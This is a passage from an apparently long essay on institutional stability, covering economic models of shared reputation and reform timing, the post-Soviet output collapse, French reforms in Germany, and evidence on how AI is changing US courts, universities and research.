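where N is the number of firms, r is the interest rate and s is the speed at which buyers learn. Suppose that r is 5% a year and s is 50% a year, that a better reputation always raises the price at the same rate, and that the cost of each further improvement rises in proportion to quality. A single firm will then provide 91% of the quality at which the extra price would just cover the extra cost. Ten firms will provide 50% of it, and fifty firms 17%. Each firm pays the full cost of its own care but has less influence on the shared reputation as the group grows.

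Winfree and McCluskey used the model to interpret the problems of apple growers in Washington State. Growers earned more for apples of the right colour, shape and size, but not for better taste, and by the early 2000s the industry worried that people no longer enjoyed eating its Red Delicious apples. A minimum quality standard or a way to trace each apple to its grower could leave every grower better off. Tracing could help because the problem arises only if buyers cannot tell which grower is responsible.

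Some groups have solved the problem themselves. *Organising Collective Reputation*, a 2016 study, applies Ostrom's theory to two groups of Hungarian winemakers who set up their own quality checks to protect a shared name. On a larger scale, New York's commercial banks founded the New York Clearing House Association. One bank's failure could frighten depositors at all the others, so each bank had an interest in the others' caution. Yue and Ingram write in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that the association limited the spread of panic. Its members knew each other well and had cooperated before, and it could inspect, punish and expel banks.

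Other industries have tried to regulate themselves and failed. After investigators exposed a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against such abuses, but their competitors suspected a ploy and stayed out. The chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, but Yue and Ingram cite research that found it did not reduce its members' pollution. The New York banks succeeded partly because they could expel a careless member. This protected a shared resource by making it less open to all, but the banks could also have used the power to expel against competitors. Antitrust law and the growth of the state later limited how far such associations could regulate themselves.

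### What one change costs other people

A change can impose an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, even if no stock wears out and no court is overloaded. Buchanan compared breaking the law to pollution. When someone takes up car theft, the victims lose their cars and every other owner pays more for insurance, locks and police. The thief does not intend these costs and has no reason to consider them. A lawful change can have similar effects. If a large hospital redesigns its referral rules, every clinic that sends patients there has to learn the new ones.

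Suppose that fifty organisations can each gain 10 by remaking their rules, but that every organisation loses 0.5 each time any of the fifty does so. An organisation that changes alone is 9.5 better off. If all fifty change, each gains 10 but loses 25, leaving it 15 worse off. An organisation that keeps its old rules while the other 49 change theirs loses 24.5, which is more than the 15 it would lose by changing too. Dixit (2009) describes collective problems of this kind as prisoner's dilemmas with many players.

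The result depends heavily on the assumed cost.

| Cost of each change to each organisation | Result of changing alone | Result for each if all fifty change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gains 9.9 | Gains 5 |
| 0.2 | Gains 9.8 | Breaks even |
| 0.5 | Gains 9.5 | Loses 15 |
| 1 | Gains 9 | Loses 40 |

At any cost between 0.2 and 10, each organisation does best by going ahead, although all would be better off if none did. Below 0.2, the same wave of change benefits everyone. The cost should also be net of any benefit to others. If the hospital's new rules also save each of the other organisations some trouble, an apparent cost of 0.5 may really be 0.1.

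The fiftieth change in this example does as much harm as the first, so stability never "runs down" in Buchanan's sense. Each change harms the group by 25 for a gain of 10. The total loss would be greater if changes did more harm when they happened together. The best number of changes may still be above zero. If an organisation had to compensate the other 49, it would owe 24.5, so it would abandon a change worth 10 but still make one worth 30.

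Setting such a charge would require an estimate of how much a rule change harms outsiders. To measure this, researchers would have to compare outsiders who deal with an organisation that has changed its rules with similar outsiders who do not, and record the time they spend adjusting and the projects they drop. Handley and Limão made a similar comparison between industries that faced larger and smaller tariff threats. But they studied a threat from one government, so their results are weak evidence of how much clinics are harmed when a hospital changes its referral rules.

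Kretzler (2024), in a master's thesis, looked at institutions more broadly, using data on political and legal institutions in 116 countries from 1960 to 2019. Countries with less stable institutions grew more slowly, especially poorer ones, and Kretzler found no sign that a moderate level of instability was best for growth. The relationship was significant over periods of twenty years but not ten. That would make sense if instability wears down a stock that takes years to build, but slow growth can also destabilise institutions. The thesis measures how instability and growth move together across countries, and does not separate reformers' gains from the losses their changes caused everyone else. It therefore cannot show whether the cost in the example should be 0.1, at which everyone gains, or 0.5, at which everyone loses.

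## What happens when many institutions change at once

When a country rewrites its commercial code, firms can ask their usual lawyers, banks and trade associations what the new rules mean. If the courts, banks and associations are all changing too, there may be nobody who knows. This is one reason to expect simultaneous changes to do more damage than the same changes made one at a time, although some reforms only work when made together.

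### Fast layers and slow ones

In 1999, the writer Stewart Brand published a well-known account of how societies absorb change, which Long Now's *Pace Layers* reprints with light edits. Brand divided society into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Williamson's levels have a similar order, but Brand drew on ecology. In a coniferous forest, a needle changes within a year, a tree's crown over several years and the whole forest over about a thousand. A shock can kill the needles while the forest survives. In society, people try new things in fashion and commerce, and the slower layers absorb the few that last.

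Brand thought that sudden change in a slow layer is dangerous, and he gave the French and Russian revolutions as examples. But he also thought that people need not fear technology and business changing quickly while government and culture change slowly, because such disruption "can usually be isolated and absorbed". That holds only if the slow layers keep their own pace. Brand had no measure of when a layer is moving too fast, and in a talk recorded in Saffo and Brand's *Pace Layers Thinking* (2015), he called his diagram "a data free document".

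The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the pace of change central to *The Great Transformation* (1944). English landlords began to enclose common fields for sheep in the late fifteenth century, and Tudor and early Stuart monarchs tried to stop them. Enclosure went ahead anyway, so many historians considered the policy a failure. Polanyi replied that it had slowed enclosure, which gave people who lost their land time to find other work. He thought nobody slowed the change in 1834, when Parliament cut back poor relief and left workers to a national labour market. His account of the old relief system relied partly on the commissioners who had recommended abolishing it. In the 1960s the economist Mark Blaug argued that they had greatly exaggerated its harm.

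Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, made a similar argument about politics in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He argued that schools, newspapers and city life lead people to demand more from government. Strong parties and legislatures can turn those demands into policy, but where they are weak, people resort to riots and coups. Huntington expressed this as a ratio in which political instability equals political participation divided by the strength of political institutions. Instability can therefore rise even while institutions get stronger, if participation grows faster. He had no units for either quantity, so the ratio only restates his argument. He also grouped the Soviet Union, which broke up 23 years later, with the United States and Britain as countries with strong political institutions.

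Polanyi and Huntington both compared the speed of change with the speed at which people and institutions can adjust. Neither worked out whether two changes at once do more harm than the same two changes at different times.

### When timing matters

Suppose one reform disrupts the courts and another disrupts the banks. Each causes 10 units of disruption, which may spread to other institutions, and half of all disruption carries over to the next year. One reform then causes 10 units in its first year, 5 in its second and 2.5 in its third, for a long-run total of 20. Two reforms cause 40, whether a government introduces them on the same day or ten years apart. In any model where disruption passes between institutions in fixed proportions, the total is the same regardless of timing.

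The timing of shocks matters if institutions share a limited capacity for repair, such as the time of experienced judges and officials. This capacity is a common-pool resource. Suppose these people can clear 5 units of disruption a year. One shock of 10 leaves a backlog of 10 in the first year and 5 in the second, for a total of 15. Two such shocks two years apart bring the total to 30. If they arrive together, the backlog is 20, then 15, 10 and 5, for a total of 50.

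| Number of shocks of 10 | Total backlog if they arrive two years apart | Total backlog if they arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 45 | 105 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,050 |

When many shocks hit at once, the total damage grows roughly with the square of their number, because each shock waits behind the others. The extra damage disappears if every institution has its own capacity to clear 5 units a year, since two simultaneous shocks then total 30. It also disappears if the shared capacity is 20 units a year, because officials can clear both shocks before the next year begins. Several simultaneous changes might therefore put a poorly staffed country years behind but cause no extra damage in a well-staffed one.

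Spreading reforms out can also delay their benefits. A right to sell land is of little use until a court will enforce the sale. Suppose these two reforms bring 10 units of benefit a year together and none alone. Delaying the second reform by two years avoids 20 units of backlog but gives up 20 units of benefit. If a unit of backlog matters as much as a unit of benefit, doing both reforms at once is as good as waiting, and it is better if together they bring more than 10 units a year.

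### A model of trust and controversy

Few researchers have modelled how AI might destabilise several parts of public life at once. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) studied a narrow case, public trust in AI systems that help governments make decisions such as who receives welfare. In their model, a person's trust depends on other people's trust, the person's initial outlook and how much controversy the person perceives. Controversy depends on a baseline rate, past trust and past controversy.

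Whether a disturbance fades in their simulations depends largely on the share of past controversy that people still remember in the next period (0.5 in the basic version) and how much new controversy each unit of existing controversy creates (0.4). These add up to 0.9, so a disturbance shrinks by about a tenth each period and takes about seven periods to halve. If the sum were 0.99, halving would take about 69 periods. If it were above roughly 1, disturbances would grow.

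The initial level of trust does not affect this result, so a high-trust country may recover from a scandal more slowly than a low-trust one. In the simulations, splitting people into two echo chambers kept the groups' trust levels different but hardly changed the point at which disturbances began to grow. Lai and colleagues also warn that recovery can be a bad sign, because controversy may die down when people with a real grievance give up.

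Because effects in the model are proportional to causes, two scandals at once do the same total harm as two scandals years apart, and only a change in the system's structure, not a scandal, can make a stable system unstable. Suppose that each unit of existing controversy creates 0.90 units of new controversy, and that a new social media platform and a new style of news reporting each add 0.06. Either one alone raises the total to 0.96, and disturbances still fade. Both together raise it to 1.02, and disturbances grow. In this model, simultaneous changes in how people hear about and react to scandals are more dangerous than simultaneous scandals.

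The model does not limit a government's capacity to respond, though such a limit was the reason timing mattered in the backlog example. It also assumes that people never change whom they listen to, and that higher trust leads to more controversy because a trusted system attracts more attention. Lai and colleagues ran their main simulations with five or ten imaginary people and have not fitted the model to data. Their work shows that such a collapse is possible under these assumptions, but not how likely it is.

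### The post-communist collapse

A much larger test came when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Within a few years, property law, prices, courts, foreign trade and, in many places, state borders had changed. In their survey of the transition, Campos and Coricelli (2002) list institutional collapse among its seven main facts, along with falls in output and capital.

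*Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) reports that by 1996, official output in ten of the fifteen former Soviet republics was less than half its 1989 level. Part of the fall reflected a shift to unrecorded business, but an estimate that allows for this still puts the fall across the former Soviet Union at 35% between 1989 and 1994. This puzzled economists, who thought central planning had been so wasteful that output should rise once it ended.

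Blanchard and Kremer attributed much of the fall in output to what they called disorganisation. Under central planning, a factory often had only one supplier for a part and one customer for its product. The planner forced each firm to deliver. When the planner disappeared, firms had to bargain with each other, and nobody could enforce a contract signed in advance.

Suppose a finished machine sells for 100 and a part for it passes through four firms. Each firm has to pay for its work before it bargains with the next, and by then the half-finished part is worthless to anyone else. Each pair of firms splits the money equally, so the third firm gets 50 from the fourth, the second gets 25 from the third, and the first gets 12.5 from the second. A mine that can sell its ore abroad for 13 will therefore refuse to supply the first firm, even though the chain would have turned the ore into a machine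 worth 100. Each extra firm in the chain halves the outside offer needed to draw the mine away.

Output can also fall because suppliers know more than their customers. In another of Blanchard and Kremer's examples, a firm needs four inputs and produces nothing if one is missing. Each supplier has an alternative use for its input, worth anywhere from zero to the input's full value to the firm, and only the supplier knows how much. The firm earns the most on average by offering each supplier 80% of the input's full value. The chance that all four accept is then only 41%, and average output falls by a quarter, even though no supplier has a more valuable use for its input.

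Fear that others will leave can do even more damage. Suppose a firm's skilled workers each have a tiny chance of a better offer elsewhere, and all must decide at the same time whether to leave. Each knows that the firm will pay less if anyone leaves, so each will accept a slightly lower outside offer than they otherwise would, which makes everyone else more likely to leave too. In Blanchard and Kremer's calculation, a firm with two such workers produces 92% of its potential output per worker, but one with three produces 21%.

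Western firms also depend on specialised suppliers, but they can often find another supplier, sue over a broken contract, pay in advance or rely on a partner who wants their business next year. Post-Soviet firms lost the planner before they had acquired any of these protections. Courts were weak, many firms were nearly bankrupt, and nobody knew which ones would survive, so a good reputation was worth little. The absence of so many protections at once fits the idea of a shared repair capacity, although Blanchard and Kremer did not model it that way.

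To test their explanation, they collected figures on 159 goods in nine countries, mostly for 1992 to 1994. They scored each good's complexity from zero, if its industry used a single input, to nearly one, if it used many inputs in equal amounts. Output fell more for more complex goods. A typical difference in complexity was associated with an extra fall of roughly 3 to 8%, depending on what else they controlled for. The average fall was 46%, so complexity explains only a small part of it. But the scores were crude, with logging rated more complex than railway equipment, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

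Surveys of shortages support this. In 1992, just after Russia freed most prices, 46% of its industrial firms said a shortage of materials was limiting production. In Kyrgyzstan a year later, a shortage of materials was the main problem for 57% of food processors and 63% of wood and paper firms, though some of this was due to inflation of 23% a month. In Poland, by contrast, the share of firms short of supplies or workers fell from 37% in January 1990, when the government introduced most of its reforms at once, to 10% in April.

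*Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeated the test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Industries with more complex domestic supply chains again had larger falls in output. But when the researchers added measures of the complexity of each industry's foreign trade, the significant factor was trade with countries outside the former Soviet Union. They concluded that the end of the communist trading bloc and the need to pay foreign suppliers in hard currency mattered at least as much as disorganisation at home.

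People also began to repair the damage themselves. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* describes how business associations formed spontaneously during the transition to help firms coordinate production and trade. Repair capacity is fixed in the backlog example, but a long crisis gives people a reason to build more of it.

### Rapid or gradual reform

Economists disagreed about whether governments should have changed the rules more slowly. Supporters of rapid reform pointed to Eastern Europe and the Baltic states, where countries that had freed prices quickly were growing again after two or three years. Many slower reformers in the former Soviet Union did much worse. Partial reform also let insiders get rich, for example by buying oil at the controlled price and selling it at the world price. Those insiders then had a strong reason to block further reform.

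Supporters of gradual reform pointed to China, where output rose. Blanchard and Kremer thought their theory could explain the difference. Chinese industry was simpler and spread over many small factories, so it had fewer long supply chains to break. The government also kept political control, continued to require some deliveries to state factories and promised to keep those factories open, which gave suppliers a reason to keep selling to them. North added that much of China's growth came from township and village enterprises, which were neither ordinary firms nor cooperatives and did not fit any economist's model of a good institution. He hoped to end general prescriptions such as "shock therapy".

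China differed from Russia in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question. Most Chinese people were still farmers, and the state did not collapse. Even Blanchard and Kremer found only a limited case for going slowly. Subsidies might keep state firms alive until better private ones appeared, but only if the wait was neither too short nor too long. They also thought there were strong reasons against subsidies, which had to be paid for with taxes and would be hard to end. Russia probably could not have copied China anyway, because its planners had already lost the power to make firms obey.

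Later research shifted attention from the speed of reform to the strength of the institutions that carried it out. Poland and the Czech Republic changed many rules quickly, but their officials could still collect taxes and enforce laws. North thought Czech reforms worked better than Russian ones partly because Czech informal norms suited the new rules. If this view is right, a government with working courts and tax offices can change a lot at once, while one without them may struggle even with gradual reform.

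### French reforms in Germany

French rule in western Germany is the best-known case in which upheaval may have helped. French armies conquered the Rhineland in the 1790s. In nine years, the occupiers abolished guilds and serfdom, introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law, and allowed peasants to buy out feudal claims on their land. Napoleon later imposed similar reforms on other parts of Germany.

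In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared eight territories that the French ruled for three to nineteen years with five others west of the Elbe. Income figures do not exist, so they instead used the share of the population living in towns of more than 5,000 people.

| Year | Urban share in territories under French rule | Urban share in the others |
|---|---|---|
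| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% |

"The Consequences of Radical Reform" (Acemoglu et al., 2011) found that French rule had no effect on the urban share of the German population by 1850, but estimated that nineteen years of it had raised that share by about 12 percentage points by 1900. Its explanation is that open trades and equal laws mattered most once there were new industries to enter, which in Germany was mainly after 1850.

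Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have worked because the French made so many of them at once, which weakened the nobles and guild masters who would otherwise have restored the old order. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned after 1815 and reversed most of the reforms, but Acemoglu and colleagues believe the balance of power had changed for good. They acknowledge that they have no evidence for this explanation, and that the reforms' benefits are statistically significant in only some of their tests.

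Other historians doubt that there were any benefits. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argued that Acemoglu and colleagues had misdated several reforms. In many places French rules lasted only three to six years, which seems too short to shape an economy ninety years later. Kopsidis and Bromley thought coal and an early start in manufacturing explained which regions industrialised first.

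The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Standard methods exaggerate the precision of a comparison among only thirteen territories, so Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, recalculated the results with a method designed for small samples. The plausible effects of nineteen years of French rule on the urban share in 1900 then ranged from a decrease of 33 percentage points to an increase of 41. Using Kopsidis and Bromley's dates removed the little remaining evidence of a benefit.

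Edwards then made a more detailed comparison, using 447 Prussian counties. Most of the counties under French rule were in the west, where landlords were weaker and industry was more advanced before the French arrived. After allowing for these regional differences, Edwards found no benefit from French rule. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for how far east each territory lay, their estimate grew, but they had only the same thirteen territories. The German evidence is therefore too weak to show that radical reform helped, nor does it support the view that such reform does lasting harm.

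### The case for upheaval

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson gave a more general reason to think that upheaval can help. He argued that stable societies accumulate groups that protect their members at everyone else's expense. These groups form slowly, because each member would prefer to let others do the work of organising, but they rarely disband. The longer a country goes without war or revolution, the more trade associations, professional bodies and unions it has, and the more rules they have obtained to keep out competitors and delay new technology.

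A small interest group has almost no reason to care about the damage it does. Suppose its members earn 1% of national income and bear 1% of any national loss. They still gain from a rule that brings them 10 million and costs the country 900 million, because their share of the cost is only 9 million. A hundred such groups could ruin a country even though each acted sensibly in its own interest. Olson used this argument to explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of the old groups, grew so much faster after 1945 than Britain, where the groups had survived.

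German history before 1800 supports part of the argument. Edwards recounts how a merchant, Jan Brügelmann, tried to open a mechanised spinning mill in the Wupper valley in 1782. The local weavers' guild and a merchant association with privileges dating from 1527 opposed him, so he built the mill in nearby Ratingen. In Silesia, landlords who took fees from their serfs' hand-made linen persuaded the Prussian state to ban machines for making it, and the industry withered. Both sets of rules were highly predictable, and both obstructed mechanisation. A society that insists on gradual change may get no change at all if the people who profit from the old rules also control the pace of reform.

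North's idea of adaptive efficiency, which is how well a society's institutions adjust to new conditions, leads to a similar worry. He thought this ability to adjust mattered more for long-run growth than how well a society used its resources at any one time. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so a society needs to let many people try theirs and to let failed ventures close, for example through bankruptcy. North also argued that organisations without serious rivals have little reason to learn, and that institutions stay stable as a result. A long period without change may therefore be a sign that competition has weakened.

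There are serious alternatives to Olson's account of the postwar miracles. West Germany and Japan had skilled workers, ruined factories to rebuild and American methods to copy, so they might have grown quickly whatever had happened to their interest groups. Many German chambers of commerce and business associations also re-formed within a few years. Sweden grew rapidly despite strong unions and a long peace. Olson replied that unions covering most of the workforce bear most of the damage they cause, so they cause less of it, but exceptions like this make the theory harder to test.

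The Soviet collapse also fits Olson's argument poorly, since it removed an old order and left most of the successor states poorer for years. Olson later answered that it had not removed enough, because managers of large state firms survived and kept lobbying for subsidies. He may be right, but then even the end of a state does not reliably remove the groups he blamed.

Nobody measures adaptive efficiency directly. Historians tend to infer it from a society's success, but then it cannot also explain that success. In his Nobel lecture, North acknowledged that flexible institutions take a long time to develop and that nobody knows how to create them quickly. An upheaval could destroy them along with the bad rules. Brügelmann, for instance, did not need a revolution because he could find different rules nearby, among the Rhineland's many small states.

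### Political upheaval and technological change

All of these upheavals came with other troubles. The French reforms came with invasion and plunder, and the post-communist ones with inflation, new borders and the loss of foreign markets. These troubles caused some of the harm that people blame on institutional change, so the same amount of change without a war or a collapsing state would probably do less damage.

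The old laws also stay in force when a new technology arrives. The end of central planning removed the only authority that made Soviet firms deliver, but a country that adopts AI still has courts to enforce contracts. The closest parallel between the two cases is the mine that leaves its usual customer for a slightly better offer. Technology creates such offers all the time, but in Blanchard and Kremer's model they break up production only if nobody can hold the parties to a deal.

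Courts do not enforce informal rules, however. Blanchard and Kremer mention nineteenth-century whalers, who had developed norms of cooperation at sea. These norms began to break down when the industry collapsed, while petroleum was replacing whale oil. Whalers had little reason to protect their reputations in a trade they expected to leave soon. A technology that threatens many occupations at once could weaken professional norms in the same way, well before it eliminates the jobs.

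The French also had replacements ready, which may matter more than the speed of their reforms. They opened a commercial court in Aachen in 1794, and the Rhineland later received a complete civil code. Soviet central planning ended before courts could take over its work. Nobody drafts replacements in advance for the practices that a new technology makes obsolete, so in this respect technological change is closer to the Soviet case.

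Help from outside may be scarcer too. Polish firms could buy from Western suppliers whose institutions had not changed, and foreign investors with plenty of cash could pay reluctant suppliers on delivery. If AI changes institutions in most rich countries within the same few years, each country will have fewer stable neighbours to rely on. Earlier technologies usually spread more slowly. The factories Polanyi wrote about took several decades to transform England, and he still thought the change came too fast for the people who lived through it.

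## How AI is changing courts, universities, research and the press

AI reached most institutions when the people who deal with them began using it to write lawsuits, essays, research papers and articles. Two law professors at Boston University, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, think AI is likely to destroy these institutions. The main reply is that they compare AI with an ideal that never existed. Records from the US federal courts allow a partial test of both views. There is some evidence on research too, but much less on universities and the press.

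### The argument that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) define institutions as the "commonly circulating norms and values" of a field such as medicine or education. Like North, whom they cite, they distinguish these norms from the hospitals, schools and courts that act under them. But they also expect institutions to promote human flourishing, assign roles within a hierarchy, develop expertise and keep some independence from outsiders. Their definition therefore seems to exclude the haggling customs of the suq and the laws of apartheid South Africa, which North's includes. If institutions are good by definition, almost any change to them will look like damage.

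Hartzog and Silbey's account of why people need institutions is close to the argument about predictable rules and investment, except that the risks are intellectual. They mean being willing to learn, criticise and speak up even though one might be wrong. A professor with academic freedom can spend years on a question that leads nowhere. A reporter can publish a story that angers powerful people because everyone understands that reporters do this. They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. But Petrov took that risk by disobeying orders, so his case is better evidence for human judgement than for dependable institutions.

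They do not measure how much intellectual risk people take, and one of their sources points to a cause other than AI. Michael Veale and colleagues at University College London observed that law firms now check students' grades earlier in their degrees, which leaves students less time to experiment. Students with little money to fall back on may feel least able to take such risks. This resembles the theory of background risk, but here recruiters make a failed experiment more damaging to a student's job prospects.

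According to Hartzog and Silbey, AI weakens institutions in three ways, even when people use it exactly as its makers intend:

- It erodes expertise. When AI is right, staff stop practising their skills and no longer pass them on. When it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake.
- It cuts short the making of decisions. If an insurer's system refuses to pay a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. Nobody can dispute a rule they cannot see, or notice that it needs to change.
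- It isolates people. In one survey they cite, of workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves, 54% came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that institutions will become "ossified and delegitimized". In their discussion of law, they also warn of unpredictability. They imagine a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000 because an AI system calculated it, and no official can explain how it reached the figure. The system might treat every similar taxpayer the same way, but none of them could know in advance what they would owe. Rigid rules are normally easier to predict, but they can still be unpredictable if nobody outside the system can read them. Such rules would violate Fuller's requirement that rules be public.

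The best evidence for this danger comes from the Netherlands, where an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and gave them no way to correct the error. Those families could not predict how the rules would be applied to them. The case does not show that every use of AI has such effects, and the system was a much older kind of software than today's chatbots. Hartzog and Silbey also rely on the claim that AI can recombine old ideas but rarely produces original ones. That claim has not held up, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Hartzog and Silbey revised the article in June 2026 but kept their verdict that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

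### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, Perlman argues that they compare AI with courts that hold power to account and universities devoted to free inquiry, although real courts and universities often fall short of these ideals. Without imperfect help from AI, someone who cannot afford a lawyer usually gets no help at all. Perlman disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had been very useful in drafting the response.

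Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thought Perlman's question obvious but somewhat beside the point. Hartzog and Silbey are mostly concerned with what holds institutions together, such as shared purpose and respect for roles, and less with how many patients or students they serve. Horwitz added that respect for roles was fading before AI. In 2020, for example, reporters at the *New York Times* criticised the editor of its opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up this decline.

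Horwitz also suggested that the two sides disagree about how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution, on the grounds that the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. Buchanan's view that a legal order takes decades to rebuild would support them, but only if AI is weakening that order.

Hartzog and Silbey say that AI harms institutions even in its best uses, so a few clear cases of institutions that work better with AI would count heavily against them. Perlman says only that the effects will vary, which is harder to refute and probably true, but does not establish that the effects are good. To test either view, researchers need an institution that kept detailed records long before AI arrived.

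AI could affect these institutions by giving them more work, by making it harder to tell who has skill or has made an effort, or by making their rules harder to predict. Only the last is a loss of institutional stability. The first two may lead to it, for instance if a university that no longer trusts essays keeps changing how it marks them, but an institution can be busy and easily fooled while its rules stay predictable.

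### Courts

For about two decades, people without a lawyer made up a steady 11% or so of civil cases in the US federal courts. Neither the 2008 financial crisis nor a later surge in immigration cases changed that share much. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases, excluding prisoners' suits and mass litigation, and found that the share rose sharply after capable chatbots appeared.

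| Measure | Before chatbots spread | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which someone represents themselves | About 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Complaints in a sample that contain AI-written text | Almost none | 18% (early 2026) |
| Entries in court records from self-represented cases in their first 180 days (earlier average = 100) | 100 | 258 (spring 2025) |

The increase came mainly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to set out the facts in good order. Patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise, increased very little, as one would expect if chatbots were helping people write complaints. The software Shah and Levy used to detect AI text also seems reliable, since it raised only one false alarm in 800 checks on complaints from before chatbots.

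This evidence still cannot prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone with an internet connection gained access to each new model at the same time, leaving no group of courts or litigants without it for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes this its main criticism. A second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), found almost the same increase in about 2.8 million filings, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and the increase remained after allowing for earlier trends. AI is therefore the most likely explanation, though nobody knows how much of the increase it accounts for.

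The federal courts have more work to do. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. If that was 11% of all suits, the courts received about 209,000 a year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented suits have since nearly doubled, which would add about a tenth to the old caseload. The workload has probably grown by more than that, because judges have to read these complaints charitably and often explain procedure that a lawyer would know. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it rarely does.

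A polished complaint is also less informative than it used to be. It once suggested that a lawyer thought the case was worth bringing, or at least that the plaintiff had worked hard on it. *The New Pro Se* found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others, and that plaintiffs who used AI won no more often than those who did not. This does not show that AI made their cases worse, since more of them were suing for the first time, and some would presumably never have filed without it.

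Some filings cite cases that do not exist. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers say that invented citations and long-discredited arguments appear throughout a recent wave of suits against companies that collect mortgage payments. The lawyers quoted in such reports often work for the companies, so they have a reason to stress how bad the suits are. But some US judges have also admitted to using AI after others noticed made-up rulings in their decisions, according to a report cited in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026). An invented case is more dangerous in a judgment than in a complaint because later litigants may rely on the judgment.

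So far, there is little sign that the federal courts have become less predictable for people who represent themselves. Shah and Levy found that these cases take about as long as before and end in much the same ways. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and Levy told MLex that it is still very rare for one to win. The bigger worry is that other litigants may face longer or less predictable waits, and these findings do not settle that. Rules on AI use also differ between judges. Some require lawyers to disclose that they used AI and others do not, so a lawyer's duties can depend on which judge gets the case.

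State courts handle more than 90% of civil cases in the United States, and they may face greater pressure because filing there is cheaper and simpler. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford University study in which more than a third of the civil suits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI. These counties are in and around Silicon Valley, so the national figure is probably lower. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 self-represented proceedings to judges in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 a year earlier, but did not link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

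The court records support Perlman on one point, since more people are bringing their own cases, many of them for the first time. But if nearly all of them still lose, they have gained mainly the chance to be heard. The records do not support the claim that AI is destroying the courts, although three years may be too short to see expertise decay.

### Universities

A degree is useful to an employer only if people who have not learned the subject usually fail to get one. Suppose 80% of students know the material. If 95% of them pass an essay assignment and only 20% of the other students do, an employer who hears that someone passed can be 95% sure that the person knows the material. If AI lets the other students pass 95% of the time too, the employer can be only 80% sure, the same as without the essay result.

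AI reached this level in law with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Shah and Levy cite a study in which it scored about 297 on a simulated bar exam, enough to qualify in every US jurisdiction that uses the test and better than roughly three-quarters of recent candidates. A supervised exam still shows what a candidate can do without help, so AI has mainly weakened the signal from work that students do at home.

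Universities can make assessments a reliable signal of students' ability again by holding more supervised or oral exams, but this takes staff time and may catch out students who chose a course because of how it was assessed. Students also can't be sure what is allowed if one teacher treats an AI-written outline as good practice and another as cheating. To find out how common this is, researchers could compare how universities punish similar conduct in different departments and years. Hartzog and Silbey offer no such evidence. They cite a dispute at Northeastern University over a professor's use of AI, and a survey in which half of school students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Both concern trust, which matters to a university's standing but doesn't show whether students can predict its rules.

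In 2025 the State Bar of California revealed that it had used AI to draft some of the questions on its licensing exam. Candidates had prepared for years without knowing this. The harm depends on whether the questions were fair and covered the published syllabus, because an exam with good questions is as predictable when AI drafts them as when people do.

In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger expects the university to survive AI, though perhaps in a form we will not like. In North's terms, the university may continue as an organisation after losing the rules and norms that made it an institution.

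### Research

Editors felt the effects of AI early. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily closed to new ones, a case that Shah and Levy use to introduce their study of the courts. Academic journals face a similar problem. In June 2026, TaxProf Blog reported that Perlman had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to produce a law review article from a single prompt in less than an hour (*Perlman*, 2026). Length, fluency and full footnotes are no longer evidence that an author spent months on a subject.

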